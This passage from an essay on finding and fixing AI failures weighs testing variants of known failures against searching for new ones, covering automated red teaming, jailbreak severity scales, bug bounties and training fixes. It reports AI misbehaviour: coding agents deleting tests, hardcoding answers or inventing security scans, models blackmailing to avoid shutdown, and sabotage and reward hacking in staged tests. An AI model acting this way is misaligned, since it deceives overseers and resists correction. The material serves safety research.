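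Suppose a test set contains 60 sessions that resemble a deleted test and 40 that resemble an invented security scan, all with a confidence of 1. The first deleted test that the team finds has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the 60 sessions and 0 to the others, so it scores 60 × 0.8 = 48. A second deleted test is closer to half of the 60, with a similarity of 0.85, and adds 30 × (0.85 − 0.8) = 1.5. The first invented scan adds 40 × 0.8 = 32. Under the older method, each of the three would have earned one point.

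The formula gives little credit for a new failure type that few sessions resemble. If only one session in the set resembled an invented scan, finding it would add 0.8, less than the second deleted test added. Bansal and Weld intended this, and they criticize the older method for valuing an extremely rare mistake as highly as one in a region with many inputs. Their approach therefore suits a system with a moderate number of fairly common failure types. A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions would almost certainly be missing from their test sets, which contained at most 5,000 inputs.

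Nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are, so for each unchecked input the search estimates the chance of a mistake and how much a mistake there would add to U. It then checks the input for which the product of these two estimates is highest. Each mistake it finds raises the estimated chance of others in the same cluster but lowers the value of finding them.

Bansal and Weld tested their search on three collections of text and one of cat and dog photographs. They had left black cats out of the training photographs to create a blind spot. Their search scored 24% to 46% higher than the older method, and 48% to 74% as high as a similar search that was given the location of every mistake. Among the photographs, most of the older method's first finds were tabby cats near a cage, while their search found a more varied set.

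Some of this advantage was guaranteed, because the new search was designed to maximize the score Bansal and Weld used and the older one was not. On that score, the older method did worse than checking the inputs the classifier was least sure about. Bansal and Weld did not test whether fixing a varied set of mistakes makes a classifier more reliable. They wanted to help people understand the limits of a classifier built by someone else, and they suggest that other methods are probably better for improving one.

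### Varied attacks and broader training

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem at OpenAI when they trained one language model to attack another (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). If the attacker is rewarded only for success, it learns to repeat nearly the same attack. If it writes attacks on request instead, they vary more but hardly ever work.

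In their solution, a language model first lists many different goals for the attacker, because a target model that refuses to explain how to hijack a car may still explain how to launder money. Each goal has its own test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward if a new attempt differs in style from its earlier ones. In the results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, a higher variety score means the attacks were less alike.

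| How the attacker worked | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote attacks on request, without a reward | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Added reward for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 |

The full method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied. But they covered fewer goals than the researchers had planned. The researchers used a general filter for harmful content to judge whether an attack had succeeded, and the attacker mostly learned to trigger the filter without pursuing its assigned goal. Its success rate was only 3% on the tests written for the individual goals. The variety in the table is therefore mainly in how the attacks look, and is weak evidence of how many kinds of harmful answer they produced.

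*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, argues for making the training data itself broader. Its author, who spent about two decades in a lab that built neural networks as models of the brain, compares the training data to an island. For a network that has learned to recognize forks with three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake in the middle of the island. A fork with six is in a bay, beyond the data in one respect but close to it in others. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea. The author puts a chatbot that finds itself running the world roughly as far out, and thinks haste could lead developers into that situation.

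The post recommends adding a small share of training examples about decisions that matter much more than a chatbot's usual ones. In one example, a user argues persuasively that the AI should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the AI realizes that it could influence people to run the world in a way that almost everyone would prefer. The post also recommends varying the setting and wording of each decision, which means collecting variants. On this view, breadth and variants serve different purposes, and the question is how much effort to give each.

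This approach does not require anyone to observe a failure first, which is a great advantage if the first one would be catastrophic. But it covers only failures that someone can imagine, a limit Koopman also sees in closed-course testing and simulation. The author found little research directly testing the idea on alignment, and warns that it might backfire. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power and a final stage teaches it to describe itself as a helpful assistant, a model that reasons well might conclude that the description is false.

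### False novelty, trivial finds and single examples

Automated searches need a score for novelty, and an attacker can raise that score without finding anything new. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker did this by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, so they had to penalize length to discourage it. One method they compared it with scored four times as high for variety as the attacker that aimed only for success, yet its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". *DiveR-CT* (2024), another study of automated red teaming, reports that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from past ones can encourage variety at first but works less well as training goes on.

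More recent work has tried to check whether the failures found are really varied. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the unsafe answers a search collects are distinct failures or repeats of a few similar behaviours, and measures how much they differ. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) argues that a search needs both breadth and depth, because a good average can hide skills the search has neglected. But its table of failure rates by skill includes only clusters with more than 100 occurrences, so it can't show how well the search does on rarer ones.

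*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups the failures it finds into clusters and reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of clusters. It presents this as evidence that the number of clusters reflects real differences among failures. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because more errors can easily produce more clusters even if the underlying causes are the same.

Even a failure that is really new may be trivial. The prompt injections in Beutel and colleagues' study had goals such as making a model mention that the user had won a car, or answer in the style of a pirate. An attacker that achieved 200 such goals would produce 200 different outputs, but they could all come from the same failure, the model obeying instructions in the content it reads. An expert would still have to look through the outputs to find that out. Bansal and Weld's formula would not help much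 either, because it weights inputs by the classifier's confidence and ignores how much damage a mistake would do.

The final objection is that one example of a new failure type may not be enough to fix it, as the toy example with 64 rules showed. Advocates of breadth can accept this and still put the search first, because if a language model writes the variants, experts can spend most of their time looking for the next type. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) similarly recommend separating the discovery of failures from their resolution, arguing that adding data alone is too slow for rare and dangerous situations. They are describing a tool built by their own company, Mobileye.

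That plan works only if repairs keep pace with discoveries, because each new type still has to go through the rest of the find-and-fix loop. A team that finds types faster than it can repair them builds up a backlog, and it has to track each unresolved failure and recheck it whenever the AI changes. In Chang and colleagues' model, group fixes can leave a slightly larger backlog than patching one situation at a time in the early rounds, but patching one at a time eventually leaves a larger backlog that lasts longer.

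## The case for deciding by expected harm

A team can decide how to spend each hour by asking which use of it would avert the most harm, instead of always favouring variants or always favouring search. Working on the first variants of a common failure usually averts more harm than searching for new failure types, because it removes most of that failure. Search becomes the better use of time once work on further variants achieves little.

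For an hour spent on variants of a known type, the harm averted is:

F × H × R

F is how often the failure still occurs, H is the average harm it does each time, and R is the share of the remaining failures that the hour would remove. For an hour of search, the harm averted is:

N × F′ × H′ × R′ − C

N is the number of new types the team expects to find in the hour. F′ and H′ are the expected frequency and harm of a new type, and R′ is the share of it that a fix would remove. C is the harm the team could have averted by spending the repair hours on something else. If a fix makes the system refuse harmless requests, the team should subtract that harm too, in either case.

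### An invented example

Suppose a coding agent deletes tests in 2 of every 10,000 sessions. Collecting variants and training on them removes 80% of these failures in the first ten hours, and half of what is left in each ten hours after that.

| Hours spent on variants | Failures removed per 10,000 sessions | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Second ten | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |
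| Fourth ten | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Search takes 20 hours on average to find a new failure type, such as an invented security scan, that causes 0.5 failures per 10,000 sessions. Ten more hours of work on that type remove 80% of those failures, or 0.4. Over the full 30 hours, that is about 0.13 failures removed for every ten hours. If all failures are equally harmful, the team should switch to search after 20 hours on deleted tests, because the second ten hours there remove 0.2 failures and the third ten remove only 0.1.

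If new failure types are ten times as harmful as deleted tests, every ten hours spent finding and fixing them avert as much harm as preventing 1.3 test deletions. That is more than the second ten hours on variants would avert, but not more than the first ten would, so the team should spend ten hours on variants and then switch to new types.

The team does not need a precise estimate of harm. If a new type is between 1.5 and 12 times as harmful as a deleted test, the team should start with variants and switch to search after ten hours. It should start with search only if the ratio is above 12. However, a small chance of disaster can change which should come first. Suppose 99 new types in 100 are as harmful as a deleted test and the other is 1,000 times as harmful. The average is then about 11, so the team should start with variants. If two in 100 are that bad, the average is about 21, so it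 should start with search. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance when the failure has never occurred, so the calculation depends on a guess for the worst failures.

The better choice also depends on the size of the budget. With 50 hours, a team that spends 20 on variants and 30 on search removes 2.2 failures, compared with just under 2 if it spends all 50 on variants. With 40 hours, the same plan finds the new type but leaves no time to fix it, so the team would do slightly better to stay with deleted tests.

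If each new type occurred only once in 10 million sessions, as in the earlier agent with 10,000 failure types, and finding and fixing one still took 30 hours, the team should spend its first 110 hours on variants.

### When blocked attackers find another way

Both formulas hold only if preventing a failure prevents its harm. But when people cause the failure on purpose, some of the people the team blocks will do the same harm another way. If half of them do, every return in the example halves, but the team should still switch at the same point.

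Sometimes nearly all attackers have an alternative. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity work, to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the new classifier took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, because the US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning of Amazon's report.

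Attackers can also move to a different company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks against four leading models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI put the cost of breaking each of the two weaker models at under $300. An attacker who gives up on one of the stronger models could therefore switch to a weaker one, although the test doesn't measure how many would.

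Developers who value each fix separately can decide against useful work. If two companies' models share a weakness, each company can calculate that fixing its own model would achieve nothing while the other model remains vulnerable, even though fixing both would achieve a great deal. The same problem arises within a single system. Suppose three jailbreaks lead to the same harmful answer and every attacker knows all three. Blocking the first two averts no harm and blocking the third averts all of it, so a team that values each fix separately would never start.

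It should therefore value such fixes as a set, or look for one that works on all three routes. The guard that Peng and colleagues trained reads only the user's input, so it has to recognise a harmful request inside a table, a program or a cipher. A guard that also reads the model's answers can catch the harmful content whatever the request looked like, unless the answer is also encoded. Anthropic uses guards of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers.

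Even a guard that reads answers leaves some routes open to attackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company protects models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Besides using a publicly known jailbreak, attackers might find one on their own, buy one, exploit a trusted customer's exemption from the guards, steal the model, or learn enough from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considers each of these other routes unlikely. But closing the easiest route gives attackers a reason to try the harder ones, so these estimates may need revising as the defence improves.

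Something similar can happen without an attacker. An agent that has learned not to delete tests may hardcode the expected answers instead, and the developer still ends up with broken code that passes its tests.

### Failures too serious to wait for

Teams usually start collecting variants of a failure after it has happened. That delay is tolerable when a model reports a security scan it never ran. A few hundred users might receive false reports before the team notices the problem and fixes it, and most of them could run the scan themselves.

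Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to suit low-stakes failures because developers have time to patch those before much harm builds up. It may be inadequate on its own if a single harmful output can do great damage. They say developers' time to respond depends on whether an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the model or only a few, and on whether people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for something dangerous. If people do start with something minor, the developer may get a warning.

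Anthropic's safeguards report depends heavily on the first of these. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain, and the company expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needs only one answer could wait for such a day. Even a three-month project would have 9 to 18 days of access at those rates, although Anthropic adds that most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. The company acknowledges that protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance is enough.

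The team has to arrange to first observe failures of this kind in a test, for example by paying outsiders to cause them. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its CBRN safeguards, paying more for techniques that covered more questions and drew better answers. It estimated that a skilled tester might need about 50 hours, which makes the top payment about $520 an hour.

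A severe failure can deserve testing with many variants even if it is rare, because attackers look for it and can try repeatedly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports the chance that a single attempted attack gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against the first model and 69% against the second. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder to get through than others. Still, cutting the 1.4% rate tenfold would lower the 20-attempt figure to about 3%, which would be worthwhile even though the failure already looks rare.

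A team also can't use Gray Swan's success rates directly as F, the frequency in use. To get F, it would have to multiply the success rate by the number of people who attempt such an attack, a number few developers can know. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, in which Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs, doesn't give a frequency for ordinary work either.

### How developers rank jailbreaks

In its 2025 report, Anthropic declined to calculate expected harm. It wrote that there were no solid real-world statistics on AI helping people make CBRN weapons, and that nobody could state the expected damage with confidence. Instead, it chose to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles on those paths.

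In practice, this meant that Anthropic gave priority to universal jailbreaks. When it announced the safeguards, it said they were not meant to stop narrower jailbreaks or problems unrelated to CBRN weapons. Its rewards followed the same priority. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asks for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, and the form described in *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) accepts universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats.

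By June 2026 Anthropic had a finer ranking for cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution; narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so one of its aims was to keep the remaining ones narrow. In the formula's terms, Anthropic was trying to lower H while accepting that F would not reach zero.

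Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or task |
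| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Adding the four scores roughly corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities, as the expected-harm formula does, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is also automatically rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use, just as a zero in any term of the formula makes the product zero.

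Capability gain accounts for displacement because Anthropic measures it against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The 2025 safeguards report instead measured harm against a fixed baseline, the tools attackers had in 2023. With a fixed baseline, a developer can't excuse a weakness by pointing out that competitors' models now have it too.

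Other organisations have published their own scales. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a common framework. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's draft. Kumari, in *Explained*, writes that the framework is meant to help developers identify which weaknesses need attention.

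The bug bounty programme 0DIN ranks jailbreaks differently. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to the share of vendors and models that a technique affects. Another 30% depends on how many harmful subjects the technique works on, and the last 30% on how fully the answers supply the prohibited content. A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers that are 80% complete, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula has no separate term for how dangerous the content is.

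The two approaches can score the same jailbreak differently. If it works on every company's model, 0DIN's score goes up, but Anthropic's may go down because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Both make sense, because a single developer wants to know what its own fix would achieve, while a programme that reports to many developers wants to know how many of them need to act. One developer's fix can look pointless when attackers have other models to use, but they lose those alternatives if every developer acts.

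Software security has long used severity scores such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security practitioners, argues that organisations misused CVSS as their main guide to what to fix first. It cites research in which choosing flaws by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to the commentary, it achieves the same coverage with one-eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

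Anthropic's criteria for ease and discoverability partly meet this criticism, but they predict use without counting actual uses. They also leave out what the model can do in a given product. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. It would also prefer an independent body to own any common scale, since developers would otherwise be grading weaknesses in their own products. It suggests giving the scale to a project that its author helped found at OWASP, a software security organisation.

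### Harms nobody has ranked

Severity rankings can steer a search toward harms that people have already imagined. A tester who can earn $26,000 for a universal jailbreak about biological weapons has little reason to report a strange failure that fits no category. A coding agent that makes up a security scan would score zero on every jailbreak scale, because nobody jailbroke it. The value of finding such a failure depends on H′, the expected harm of a type nobody has seen, and a ranking of known harms doesn't provide an estimate of H′.

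Export controls that followed Amazon's report led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every user from 12 June to 1 July, even though Anthropic placed the jailbreaks reported up to then in its lowest category. A ranking based on what attackers gain leaves out the harm from such a suspension. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites the case to argue that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains still matter. The example is imperfect because the government may have overestimated the danger.

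One reply is that ranking by harm doesn't restrict the methods testers can use. Anthropic's bounty, for example, rewards a universal jailbreak reached by any technique, so a new kind of failure that leads to a familiar harm still earns a reward. This works as long as there are far fewer serious harms than ways to cause them, which seems likely for weapons but less likely for agents that do many kinds of office work.

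Developers can also leave room for judgement. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers may raise a jailbreak above its calculated level but never lower it. They might do so, for example, if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous output, is unlikely to be fixed soon, or becomes worse in combination with other open weaknesses. This makes the ratings more cautious, but only for failures that someone has reported and a reviewer has recognised as important.

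Observed misuse can also correct a ranking. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that the ability to orchestrate an attack now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does, and that shared frameworks would have to change accordingly. This could affect Anthropic's own severity scale, which rates capability gain highest for jailbreaks that help technical experts. But the evidence comes from accounts that broke existing rules and that existing monitoring caught, so it can show that a known harm takes a new form but is much less likely to reveal a harm nobody was watching for.

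Developers do add new harms to their lists. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it later published one for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can commit sabotage without being jailbroken, so a search for jailbreaks alone would have missed it. Still, someone had to think of sabotage before it could be added to the list. A team that takes the objection seriously can keep some of its search hours outside the ranking and let experts use them to investigate whatever looks strange, accepting that many of those hours will produce nothing.

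### Leaving the variants to machines

The worked example assumed that experts do all the work. If language models write the variants and judge most of the results, each round might take one hour of an expert's time instead of ten. Each expert hour spent on variants would then remove ten times as many failures, but the gains would also run out sooner. After five hours the team has removed 1.975 of the 2 deleted tests per 10,000 sessions, and searching for new failure types becomes the better use of the next hour.

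| | Experts write the variants | Machines write the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours on deleted tests | 20 | 5 |
| Expert hours to find and fix one new type | 30 | 21 |
| New types fixed within 50 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Failures removed per 10,000 sessions | 2.2 | About 2.8 |

If machines wrote the variants, the team would also have three hours left over. Most of its time would then go to search, even though search would be no faster.

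Anthropic has reported how quickly the automated work can be done. It applied the proliferation method from Peng and colleagues to about 16,000 jailbreak prompts from an earlier round of testing by outsiders, which it divided by date. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

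Dividing the prompts by date makes this a more realistic test than attacks generated from fixed recipes, because people wrote the later prompts while trying to get past a working defence. As in the tests by Peng and colleagues, though, nobody tried to get past the new classifier itself. The repair also made the classifier block more of the harmless biology questions in one set of difficult science questions, up from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that generating more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably solve this, and that work can also be automated.

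Software can do some of the sorting too. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes 0DIN modules that score how much prohibited content a model's answer contains, on topics including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. 0DIN factors these scores into the overall rating it uses to decide how to handle a report. Contributors can add modules for other subjects.

Developers already divide the work this way. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI combines scalable automated tests with deeper expert assessments, and that Google DeepMind runs automated evaluations alongside manual red-teaming by specialist teams. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions and runs its benchmarks on each new model.

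Experts still have to make the estimates the formula needs, such as how much harm a new failure could do and whether blocked attackers would have another route. This takes time for every failure type the search finds, so a team that frees 15 hours by automating its work on variants should expect to spend some of them on these estimates.

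## Whether training on one failure protects against others

The expected-harm formulas count only the failures of its own type that a fix prevents. If training against deleted tests also makes a coding agent more honest about security scans, variants are worth more than the formulas show, and search is worth less. Suppose that, in the invented example, the first ten hours on deleted tests also halve the rate of every unseen failure type, from 0.5 to 0.25 failures per 10,000 sessions. Even if the rarer types are no harder to find, ten hours of search and repair then remove only about 0.07 failures, so the team should spend 30 hours on variants before switching, instead of 20. With ten such types, the carry-over alone would remove 2.5 failures, more than deleted tests caused before any training.

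How much protection carries over probably depends on how much the new failure differs from those in the training data. An agent trained not to delete Python tests might later delete a Rust test, delete a test during a long session with unfamiliar tools, or report a scan it never ran. Researchers use "generalization" for all three cases, but most of their evidence covers the same failure with new wording or in a new setting, and very little covers a different failure.

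### Training near the test and far from it

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tried to remove this behaviour from the company's own models. They measured it with honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

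The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of variants, scenarios structured like the honeypots that each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted. The misalignment rate fell only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test.

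Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. Claude wrote them with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception, which the researchers removed before training. The new responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had tended to ignore the bait. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

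A third dataset contained no bait at all. In it, a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers have been exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. The assistant has no goal of its own to protect and takes no action, so these conversations are a long way from the honeypots. They worked just as well, with far less data. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which developers measure training text.)

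| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, assistant also reasons about ethics | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | Not stated | 19% |

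The last row of the table casts doubt on the apparent advantage of distant training data. As a final step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the advice barely helped, even though the model that wrote the responses already had instructions to follow the constitution. Skipping the rewriting of users' questions instead raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error.

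None of the honeypot datasets that Kutasov and colleagues describe had its responses rewritten the way the advice set's were. The advice set's 28-fold reduction in data could therefore come from its distance from the test, its better responses, or both. Separating the two effects would require a honeypot dataset with responses rewritten that way and the same number of tokens. With the scenarios held fixed, better responses cut the rate from 15% to about 3% in honeypot-like scenarios and from 19% to about 1% in advice, so the evidence that responses matter is much stronger than the evidence that distance does.

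Distance may still matter for failures outside the honeypots. The researchers ran several of the trained models through an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which tests for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, although the difference in rewriting affects this comparison too. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on honeypot-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. The two models also differ in many other ways.

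Training close to a test also makes the test less useful. After such training, a failure rate of 1% could mean that the model is safer or only that it has learned to handle one kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky for this reason, though they think it is sensible to train directly on the target when the problem is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They treated blackmail differently because they considered it a symptom of a much broader failure. A team has to judge whether a problem is narrow or broad before it knows how well the fix will generalize.

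The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training environments encourage it. If an agent deletes failing tests because it has earned rewards that way, correcting the reward may help more than giving the agent good advice.

### Examples with their reasons

In the earlier toy example, one bad transcript was consistent with 64 rules, and adding variants eliminated most of them. A developer can also tell the model which rule the examples are meant to illustrate.

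Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how the explanation given for a set of preferences affects what a model learns from later training. They wrote two documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on synthetic texts discussing the first document, and another copy on texts discussing the second. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy that had learned about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other favoured pro-American political positions. Because the conversations were identical, this difference must have come from the explanations.

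The same method worked on a more serious problem, harmful self-preservation. The researchers wrote a document about self-preservation that explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two larger models on texts about this document, then on short conversations that showed the intended behaviour. In the test, each model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could do harm to prevent this. Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With training on conversations that included step-by-step reasoning, but without the explanatory texts, the rates were 48% and 14%.

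The fix carried over from short conversations to long sessions with email tools, which is a large change of setting. But the document dealt directly with self-preservation, which the test also provoked. This is a demanding test on a held-out variant, but it doesn't show that the models would also stop other failures, such as inventing security scans. The explanations may also matter less when examples are plentiful. As the number of conversations increased towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the explanatory texts, provided the conversations included reasoning.

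Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with covering more cases. They started with five rules and either added the reasons for each or split each into many more specific rules, keeping the two documents equally long. The longer list of rules is the closest thing in their study to a collection of variants. Both additions reduced misalignment, but their effects differed more on one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the five bare rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%.

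Explanations can also help when they are only distantly related to the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind persisted through further reinforcement learning. Of all these experiments, this one had the training material least like its test. But it needed far more text than the advice did, and the full collection exceeded 300 million tokens. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories helped. They suspect that portraying good psychological health matters, but any story about a kind and ethical AI might have the same effect.

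### The same failure in a new setting

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 blackmailed people mainly because of a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not prepare Claude 4 to act on its own with access to a company's email.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) isolates the effect of setting by presenting each harmful request once as an ordinary chat message and twice in versions where the model can carry it out with tools. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat messages but often went ahead with the same requests when they had tools. Refusal is associated with a particular pattern of activity inside a language model, and this pattern was weaker in the tool-using versions. The weaker pattern explained only part of the difference, so strengthening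 it would probably not fully fix the problem.

Much smaller changes can also matter. In one of Anthropic's sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model then treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. A set of variants that always used the name Claude would not have revealed this.

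Developers can vary the setting with little effort. Anthropic took training environments built around harmful requests in chat and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions, without changing the users' messages. Although the tools were never useful for the task, models trained partly in these environments improved faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction but small, though significant, where they report the result. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

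For the team with the coding agent, this suggests that a thousand cases of deleted tests, all from short Python sessions, are a poor set of training examples. Varying the tools, session length and developer's instructions would probably help more than repeating the same scenario in other programming languages.

### Ten failures and their hidden tests

In the broadest study of repairs, Chen and colleagues had AI agents choose the training methods for ten failures. For each failure, they gave the agents scores on three to five tests without showing them the questions, and kept one more test hidden. The hidden test differed from the visible ones much more for some failures than for others.

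| Failure | Tests the agents tried to improve | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Choices in text-adventure games, and a separate test | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violation | Three collections of privacy cases | Cases under one data protection law, from one of those collections |
| Deception | Three parts of one test of lying under pressure | A separate test with a different incentive to deceive |
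| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions in ordinary text tasks | Hostile instructions aimed at an agent that uses tools |

On the visible tests, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On the hidden tests, the top method for every failure beat the untrained model. The researchers also used Petri, a tool that has one model invent scenarios and question another over several turns. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and conversation length.

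The methods also worked on larger models. The larger model had 4.7 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for power seeking, 4.5 times as many for deception and only 1.8 times as many for jailbreaks. The largest of these models had about 14 billion parameters, so the main experiments provide little evidence about the biggest commercial systems.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that audit, so the result doesn't show how well the repair would carry over to a different audit.

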